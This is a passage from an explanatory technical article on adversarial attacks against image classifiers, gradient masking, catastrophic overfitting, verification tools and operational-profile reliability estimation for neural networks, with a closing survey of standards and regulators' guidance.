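To see this, take a classifier that computes one weighted sum of 784 pixels and changes its answer when an attack shifts the sum by more than 7. If every weight is 0.05, the FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ shifts the sum by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, which is enough. The JSMA at its limit of 112 pixels shifts it by at most 112 × 0.05 = 5.6, which is not. Now suppose instead that ten pixels have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of zero. The FGSM shifts the sum by only 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 5, but the JSMA can shift it by 20. (Both calculations assume that the pixels have room to change in the harmful direction.)

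The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seems to owe some of its resistance to thresholding in its first layer, which works only against small changes. The layer uses 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight, so the layer just compares each pixel's brightness with a few thresholds. A small change to a black pixel leaves it below the thresholds and does not affect the rest of the network. The JSMA turns black pixels white, which takes them past any useful threshold.

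Even for max-norm changes, the network's resistance depends on the $\epsilon$ used in training. Its accuracy under PGD falls sharply soon after $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a failed attempt to retrain it with larger values of $\epsilon$. A robustness figure therefore needs to come with the kind and size of change it covers.

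### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail because the gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Both attacks can miss a misclassified input in the toy network. Multiplying both class scores by 2,000 leaves every label unchanged, so the network still misclassifies (0.5, 0.6). But at the seed (0.6, 0.5) the scores are now 200 and 0, and the probability of B is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the FGSM returns the seed unchanged for every value of $\epsilon$. The JSMA also fails, because every derivative is zero when it uses probabilities, and it still has no first input to choose when it uses scores. A tester who relied on these two attacks would report that the network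 is robust at this seed.

PGD from random starting points does better here. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an eighth of the allowed region lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so 20 random starts have a 93% chance of landing there at least once. An attack designed for this network would be even quicker. Replacing the loss with the difference between the two class scores would make the gradient nonzero, so a single FGSM step would reach (0.5, 0.6).

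Defensive distillation, the retraining method mentioned earlier, masked gradients in much the same way. It made the class scores so large that the softmax probabilities hardly responded to small changes in the input. Carlini and Wagner defeated it by basing their attack on the scores instead of the probabilities. Rounding the inputs or processing them with random steps can also mask gradients.

Some simple checks can reveal that an attack is not working. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes several:

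- PGD should leave the network with lower accuracy than the FGSM does.
- Accuracy should fall steadily as $\epsilon$ grows, and reach zero when the attack has no limit.
- Running PGD for many more steps should make little difference. The paper's own test used 2,000.

The rescaled toy network fails the second check because FGSM never moves the seed, even with no limit on the perturbation size. Passing all the checks removes some common reasons to distrust the result, but it does not prove robustness.

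### Catastrophic overfitting

The most striking cases of networks that pass FGSM tests and remain fragile come from adversarial training, which trains a network on attack inputs with the seeds' labels. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
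|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM inputs | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD inputs | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM inputs is by far the most robust of the three when tested with FGSM, but it is the least robust when tested with PGD, slightly worse than the network with no defence.

This network also classified FGSM inputs more accurately than unaltered images, which is suspicious. The FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern it adds can carry information about that label. A network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to recognize them, an effect called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the FGSM's very restricted set of inputs. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, a 2018 paper, reports a similar gap, though accuracy did not fall quite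 to zero. Its adversarially trained networks scored 94.9% under the FGSM and 6.1% under PGD on MNIST, and 85.3% and 10.4% on CIFAR-10.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the problem catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM inputs classified 85.18% of ordinary images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the allowed region was alone enough to raise accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. A step of $2\epsilon$, which pushes every pixel to the limit again, returned it to 0.00%. Plain FGSM inputs change each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ or not at all, so Wong and colleagues suggest that the network never learns to handle the changes in between.

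The collapse is sudden. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD dropped sharply at around the 13th pass through the training data. Accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time, so a developer who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement. Random starts may only delay the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports a collapse after about 30 passes for plain FGSM training and after about 180 for a faster variant, which appears to be the one with random starts.

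In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) link the collapse to pixels with very small derivatives. The FGSM still moves these pixels by the full $\epsilon$, although their derivatives predict little about the effect of such a large step. Setting the smallest derivatives to zero before taking the sign leaves those pixels unchanged, and Golgooni and colleagues found that this gave competitive accuracy under attack on several datasets.

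### What testers use instead

Researchers now rarely accept an FGSM result as evidence of robustness. Wong and colleagues, who argue for using FGSM in training, tested their networks with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. They note that stronger attacks defeated many earlier defences, and that weak attacks can make a network seem more secure than it is.

A common starting point for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses differences between class scores instead of the usual loss. The third looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth searches at random and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. The network succeeds on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. Combining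 attacks can lower the bound a great deal, because they may succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, the share classified correctly under both could be as low as 20%.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. To find such a weakness, the tester studies how the defence works and designs an adaptive attack against it. Switching from the loss to the score difference on the rescaled toy network is an example. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may get different results on the same network. They are still necessary for any network with an unusual defence, because its developer may have tuned the network, deliberately or not, to do well against the standard set.

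### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Verification replaces the search for a bad input with a calculation that covers every allowed input. The simplest method tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Around the toy seed (0.6, 0.5) with $\epsilon = 0.04$, $x_1$ lies between 0.56 and 0.64 and $x_2$ between 0.46 and 0.54. So $h_1$ is at least 0.02, and $h_2$ and $h_3$ are always zero. The score for A is at least 0.02 and the score for B is 0, which proves the label is A throughout the region.

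The same calculation can fail on a robust input. Around (0.9, 0.7) with $\epsilon = 0.04$, $h_1$ is at least 0.12 and $h_3$ lies between 0.32 and 0.48. The score for A is therefore at least 0.44, while the score for B could be as high as 0.48. No input gives both of these values, because $h_3$ adds the same amount to both scores, but the calculation bounds each score separately. A verifier can solve the problem by cutting each input's range in half and checking the four smaller regions separately. In the worst of them, the score for A is at least 0.48 and the score for B is at most 0.44, so the proof succeeds. This strategy, called branch and bound, can become very slow because a large network may require an enormous number of cuts.

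When verification finishes, it can show how closely an attack estimates a network's robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on FGSM inputs with random starts. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, its accuracy was 97.53% under PGD, and an exact method verified 96.8%, so PGD overestimated its robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. The verification was too large to finish at $\epsilon = 0.3$, or for any of their networks trained on harder data than MNIST.

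Verifiers have since become much more capable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for a VGG-16 photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. But 18 properties are very few, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. The competition's two vision transformers were deliberately small, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and the permitted change was one brightness level.

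The CIFAR-100 part of the competition gives both an upper and a lower bound on robustness. It used 200 images, chosen after the benchmark's suppliers removed those that a quick method could verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, ran PGD and found adversarial examples for 33 images, as many as the winner did, so the networks could be robust on at most 167 images, or 83.5%. SuperSimple's own simple bounds proved robustness on none of these, while the winner proved it on 127, or 63.5% of the total. The winner left the other 40 undecided after 100 seconds each.

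Robust accuracy can be bounded more tightly for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8 brightness levels, α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the 10,000 test images and ran out of time on 1.34%, so robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. For a wider network with a limit of 2 levels, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The tradeoff for the first network's guarantee is an accuracy of only 57.19% on ordinary images. A PGD-trained network from Wong and colleagues scored 82.46% on ordinary images and 50.69% under PGD at the same 8-level limit. Its robust accuracy could still be below 35%, because the PGD score is only an upper bound.

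Verifiers are programs too, so they can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. They hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

### Retraining on the tests

A developer who finds failures with an attack will usually want to correct them by retraining. Goodfellow and colleagues built this into training from the start. They replaced the loss with an equal mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

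$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

Training generates new attack inputs at every step because the network's weights keep changing. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

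But Goodfellow and colleagues measured the improvement with the attack they had trained on, so it shows only that robust accuracy was at most 82.1%. It may have been lower, because FGSM inputs computed from the original network made the retrained one fail 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than inputs computed from its own gradient. An attack should normally work better with the network's own gradient than with another network's, so the retrained network may have been masking its gradient slightly.

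Yan and colleagues compared adversarial training on PGD inputs with retraining on inputs from coverage-guided tools. They tested both on ordinary images, on images from DeepHunter and under PGD. The table gives the accuracy of one network for each dataset:

| Network (data) | Method | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided retraining | 98.7% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
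| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | PGD adversarial training | 97.0% | 90.1% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided retraining | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD adversarial training | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Third network (SVHN) | Coverage-guided retraining | 94.3% | 84.5% | 1.1% |
| Third network (SVHN) | PGD adversarial training | 87.7% | 74.1% | 50.6% |

Each method mainly protected against the kind of change used in its training. Under PGD attack, the eight networks trained with PGD had accuracies between 9.6% and 50.6%. With coverage-guided retraining, seven had 1.1% or less. Retraining failed on the eighth, a VGG-16, which then did no better than guessing. On DeepHunter's images, coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points for the other seven networks, while PGD training lowered it by about 5 points for the SVHN networks.

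The comparison is not entirely fair to the coverage-guided tools, because they supplied a fixed batch of inputs, whereas adversarial training computes new attack inputs throughout training. A fixed batch of PGD inputs might also have done poorly.

*RobOT* brings the two sides closer together by retraining networks on fixed batches from both kinds of generator. Its own generator looks for tests that raise the loss as far as possible near the seed. At a peak of the loss the gradient is zero, so it measures how close a test $x'$ is to a peak by

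$$\mathrm{FOL}(x') = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x J(x', y)\|_2,$$

where a smaller value means a test closer to a peak. The generator keeps tests with very small values as well as tests with rising ones, to get a mixture of strong and weak attacks. The researchers ran it against Adapt, the coverage-guided tool by Lee and colleagues, for 20 minutes each, and measured the rise in accuracy on a mixture of FGSM and PGD inputs after retraining:

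| Data | Loss-guided tests | Coverage-guided tests (Adapt) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +68.0% | +54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +69.0% | +27.2% |
| SVHN | +40.0% | +34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | +27.4% | +20.5% |
| Average | +51.1% | +34.2% |

The loss-guided tests did better on all four datasets, although there were fewer of them. Much of the average advantage comes from Fashion-MNIST, and without it the averages are 45.1% and 36.5%. In a separate experiment on choosing tests from an existing collection, selecting by FOL improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than the ranking method of Feng and colleagues. That method does not use coverage, so the experiment does not show how FOL compares with selecting tests by coverage.

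Coverage-guided retraining looks far more useful here than in the study by Yan and colleagues, probably because the check was easier. Half of the attack inputs came from FGSM and half from PGD with only ten steps. The researchers describe composing the validation set once for each dataset. If they computed it from the original network and did not repeat the attacks after retraining, the retrained networks were never tested against attacks on their own gradients. The FOL measure has a related weakness, since a masked gradient is also zero. On the rescaled toy network, the unaltered seed has an FOL of 0, which is a perfect score.

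In one check, *RobOT* took networks retrained on FGSM and PGD inputs and tested them with inputs from three other generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Adapt. Their accuracy was 19% to 26% lower on average than on the attack inputs. On CIFAR-10, even the best of these networks correctly classified only 25% of the DeepXplore tests, 18% of the DLFuzz tests and 22% of the Adapt tests.

### Checking with a different attack

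Retraining can lower an attack's success rate in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the seeds, which is a real repair, or it can change the gradients so that the attack no longer finds the failures.

On the toy network, adding 0.2 to the score for A moves the boundary to the correct place, while multiplying the scores by 2,000 does not move it. From the seed (0.6, 0.5) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM finds no failure in either the corrected or the scaled version, so a developer cannot tell from its result which one is safe. PGD with enough random starts can distinguish them, because it will probably find an adversarial example in the scaled version and cannot find one in the corrected version.

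The second attack has to run on the retrained network, since the old attack inputs were computed from gradients that retraining has changed. It should also be stronger than the first, or at least use a different search method. It need not take much compute. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images to detect catastrophic overfitting during plain FGSM training, and stopped training when accuracy on the batch collapsed. The network they saved had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.00% for the one that trained to the end.

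## What the tests say about reliability in use

A network's reliability depends on which inputs its users send, and both the FGSM and the JSMA generate inputs without using that information. You therefore can't judge how often a network will fail in use from how easy it is to attack.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Suppose we divide the input space into $m$ regions. Let $\mathrm{Op}_i$ be the probability that the next input comes from region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the network's failure rate on inputs from that region. The probability that the network fails on the next input is

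$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i.$$

If each input independently causes a failure with probability $\lambda$, the probability of no failures in $N$ inputs is $(1-\lambda)^N$. When $\lambda$ is 0.001, the chance of no failures in 1,000 inputs is 37%.

The same network can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose factories in Leeds and Bristol both use the toy network to sort parts by two brightness readings. The network fails on every input where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by up to 0.2, and on no others. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes the difference between the readings by 0.2, so it turns every seed where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by less than 0.2 into a failing test. All other seeds give passing tests.

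| | Leeds | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by less than 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| Inputs in the strip | 0% | 10% |
| All other inputs | 50% | 90% |
| Correctly classified seeds that the FGSM turns into failures | 50% | 0% |
| Failure probability in use | 0% | 10% |

If each factory takes seeds from its own parts, the FGSM makes the network look very unreliable in Leeds, where it never fails, and flawless in Bristol, where it misclassifies a tenth of the parts. The attack suite supplies neither the profile nor the failure rates that the formula needs, because the attack moves the inputs away from the ones users send and searches for a bad input near each seed instead of a typical one.

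Counting faults is misleading for a similar reason. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

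Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which assesses how often the system will fail in use. The FGSM and the JSMA belong to debug testing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that even in debug testing, attacks that ignore the operational profile may waste effort on inputs users will rarely or never send. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use.

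### Bounds from random tests

A tester who wants to estimate reliability can draw inputs at random from the operational profile. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Passing 10,000 random tests puts an upper bound of about 0.0003 on the failure probability, or one failure in 3,300 inputs. One failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 0.0005.

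Unlike passing 10,000 random tests, passing 10,000 attack inputs does not put an upper bound on a network's failure probability. In Bristol, the network would pass 10,000 FGSM tests even though its failure probability is 0.1, more than 300 times the bound from the random tests.

A high failure rate under attack does not reliably predict the failure rate in use. The maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs but 0.94% of natural test images. If those 10,000 natural images were a random sample of the inputs the network receives in use, the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability would be about 0.75% to 1.13%.

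Attack results may not rank networks correctly by their reliability in use. PGD training made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fail less often under the FGSM, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

Zhao lists four conditions for the bound from random testing: independent tests, a test profile that matches use, an unchanged system and an accurate oracle. If the 10,000 images are video frames in bursts of ten nearly identical pictures, they count as only about 1,000 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. If the people checking the answers miss half of the failures, the bound doubles from 0.0003 to 0.0006. If the developer retrains the network, the bound may not hold for the new version.

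Random testing also needs about three million correctly labelled inputs, with no failures, to support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a million. Attack inputs need no new labelling because they reuse the seeds' labels, so a way to use nearby inputs in a reliability estimate too would be attractive.

### When somebody is attacking

An attacker's inputs are part of the operational profile. If a share $a$ of all inputs comes from an attacker who succeeds with probability $s$, and the failure probability on the rest is $\lambda_0$, then

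$$\lambda = (1-a)\,\lambda_0 + a\,s.$$

With the maxout figures of 0.94% and 89.4%, the failure probability rises to 1.0% if one input in a thousand is an FGSM input, and to 1.8% if one in a hundred is. An attack test supplies one of the factors in this calculation, $s$, but the value is right only for an attacker who uses the same attack with the same settings and the same access to the network.

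Real attackers also adapt. An attacker who finds an input that works can send it repeatedly, so the inputs are no longer independent and $s$ approaches 100%. The share $a$ can also jump suddenly from zero, for example when criminals discover that fooling the network is profitable. A bound based on last year's inputs would cover neither change. Zhao separates security from reliability for this kind of reason. Certified accuracy is better evidence of security because it does not depend on which allowed change to the input the attacker chooses.

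### Reweighting tests

Testers can concentrate on difficult inputs and still estimate reliability if they correct for this choice. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each result by the input's probability in use divided by its probability of selection for the test.

Suppose 1% of the digits a network reads are smudged. A tester draws 500 smudged and 500 clean digits at random, and the network fails on 50 of the smudged ones and 1 of the clean ones. The failure rate in the test is 5.1%, but the estimated rate in use is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.3%.

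This works because the tester drew at random within each group and knows how common each group is. The FGSM instead computes a single attack input from each seed and $\epsilon$, so the suite leaves out nearly all the inputs that users might send, including some on which the network fails. Weighting cannot correct for inputs that had no chance of selection. PGD starts at random points, but its later steps move the inputs, so their probability of selection is unknown.

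### A model that weights local failure rates

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed estimating both factors of the reliability formula separately and then combining them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model. Both papers demonstrate it on a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

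1. Divide the square into cells small enough for each to contain only one true class. From the distances between points with different labels, the researchers estimated a limit of 0.004013. They chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation, the technique behind likelihood-based surprise, turns the collected points into a smooth density. The density at a cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area gives $\mathrm{Op}_i$.
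3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by running the network on random points from it. The labelled data in the cell determine the right answer. If there are none, the network's own majority answer counts as right. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, the model assumes a failure rate of 1.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the products. The uncertainties in the two estimates also combine into an uncertainty for the total.

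The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when every cell had the same weight. Weighting the cells by the profile raised the estimate because the network's failures clustered near the boundary between the classes, where the data were also dense.

The network misclassified 1.80% of the test points, nearly four times the model's estimate. If those points came from the same distribution as the profile, both figures estimate the same probability, so the gap suggests that at least one of them is inaccurate.

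One possible cause is the majority vote in step 3. On the toy network, every prediction inside the strip is wrong. In any strip cell without labelled data, all the votes would go to the wrong class, and the model would record a failure rate of zero. The method assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest asking people to label inputs there. But these regions matter most, and a tester would have to find them before anyone could label inputs there.

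The published upper bound on the failure probability, 0.4899%, is also doubtful. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the variance column is mislabelled, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The model also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, that the estimates for different cells are independent, and that the collected data represent the inputs seen in use. However, developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class even when some classes are much rarer in practice.

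### Where attacks fit in the model

Step 3 uses the share of a cell's inputs on which the network fails, but an attack shows only whether it found a failing input. For example, FGSM finds a failure in the square region around the toy seed (0.6, 0.5) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the network fails on only an eighth of that region, so the failure rate to put into the formula is 0.125.

With many pixels, the FGSM can change a label that random noise would almost never change. In the earlier example of a sum over 784 pixels with weights of 0.05, suppose that the label changes if the sum shifts by 3. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the FGSM shifts the sum by 3.92 and changes the label. Independent random noise within the same limits has a chance of less than one in $10^{99}$ of shifting it by 3. The input is therefore not robust, but if random noise is the only variation in use, the inputs around it add practically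 nothing to the failure probability.

Attacks can help a tester find cells whose failure rate is above zero, but measuring that rate still requires random sampling within the cell. Estimating the profile requires a random sample of inputs from use.

Simple random sampling may never hit a rare failure, so both papers used adaptive multilevel splitting for images. This method draws random inputs, keeps the fraction closest to failing, draws new ones near those, and repeats. It moves towards failures as an attack does, but it also estimates how likely they are. If it keeps a tenth of the inputs each time and needs six rounds to reach failures, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

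### From the square to images and robots

Images have far too many possible cells to check. Merely dividing each MNIST pixel's range in half would give $2^{784}$ of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder to compress each image, to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile in this smaller space. They then measured failure rates on slightly altered images from the most probable cells:

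| Data | Test error | Average failure rate, equal weights | Failure probability, weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, weighting the cells by the profile cut the estimate by two thirds, so the network must have handled alterations better in the more common cells. Weighting made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the profile was flatter.

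These figures depend heavily on the kind and amount of alteration. Dong and colleagues let each MNIST pixel vary by up to 0.3, with every value equally likely. Handwriting does not vary like this, and a network that performs poorly on heavily speckled images may work well on clean scans. Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes within that limit can also alter a digit's true class, which contradicts the assumption that each region has a single correct class. But random noise should rarely do this, so the effect on the estimate is probably small.

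Dong and colleagues' sampling for the larger version of the model is also a problem. They picked images at random from the collected data and then weighted each by its estimated probability in use. If the data already represent use, common kinds of image appear in them more often, so the weighting seems to count their frequency twice.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 20%. The true failure probability is 2.9%. If the easy and hard inputs occupy regions of equal size, weighting the sample again gives the two groups effective weights of 0.81 and 0.01, and the estimate falls to 1.2%. A plain average over the sampled images would be correct.

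Dong and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognizes six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels, and to a real wheeled robot that recognizes five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle, but on the wheeled robot it reduced the average precision of recognition from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that adversarial training can harm reliability if it lowers performance on ordinary inputs too much.

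Later work has kept the weighted sum and tried to be more honest about the profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language-model agents, sorts requests into classes of similar difficulty and counts them in a usage log. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each class's probability. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged requests belong to class $k$, the range is

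$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \;\le\; \mathrm{Op}_k \;\le\; \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ here sets how cautious the estimate is. With 2 requests out of 100 and $s = 2$, the probability lies between 2.0% and 3.9%. If the agents fail on half of these requests, the class adds between 1 and 2 percentage points to the failure probability. Running more attacks would not narrow that range, but a longer usage log would.

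### Standards and regulators' guidance

The European standards body ETSI gives the most direct warning about coverage. Its technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes the FGSM and the JSMA as security tests and lists NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and surprise among its measures of test adequacy. But ETSI says that these measures are not sufficient to increase robustness and that testers should not rely on them alone. It also tells testers to make sure that the system was not built to recognize the adversarial examples in the test.

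ETSI also repeats the original formula's mistake of counting a neuron as covered only if every test activates it, and its text makes the same mistake. Under this definition, adding tests could never raise neuron coverage and might lower it, so a tester should not apply the formula as printed.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two relevant documents on testing. The older one, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), is a technical report on AI-based systems that introduces white-box testing for neural networks. Its table of contents, as published by the German standards institute DIN, includes adversarial examples, neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage and the effectiveness of such measures. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, complains in its review, *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, that the report gives each coverage measure only a couple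 of sentences and does not explain how valid the measure is.

The newer document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, contains requirements as well as guidance. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in November 2025 and describes its approach as risk-based, meaning that testers choose their methods according to each system's risks. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), lists specialist coverage measures separately from the common ones. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, covers robustness. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes it as a guide to choosing between statistical, formal and empirical methods.

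*Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) explains that conventional assurance in aviation combines structural coverage with tests based on requirements. If those tests leave some code unexecuted, the software may do something that no requirement describes. Neuron coverage doesn't reveal missing requirements in the same way, because individual neurons have no requirements of their own.

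The European aviation regulator, EASA, issued updated guidance on machine learning in March 2024, asking developers to define the conditions in which their system will operate and to check that their data cover those conditions. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

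The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* likewise calls for evidence from every defined operating scenario, using test data kept separate from the training data. This kind of coverage concerns real-world conditions instead of neurons, so it is much closer to the operational profile. But a list of scenarios does not show how often each one occurs. If fog is present in a tenth of the tests but only a hundredth of the flights, the tester still has to weight the failure rate in fog by one hundredth.
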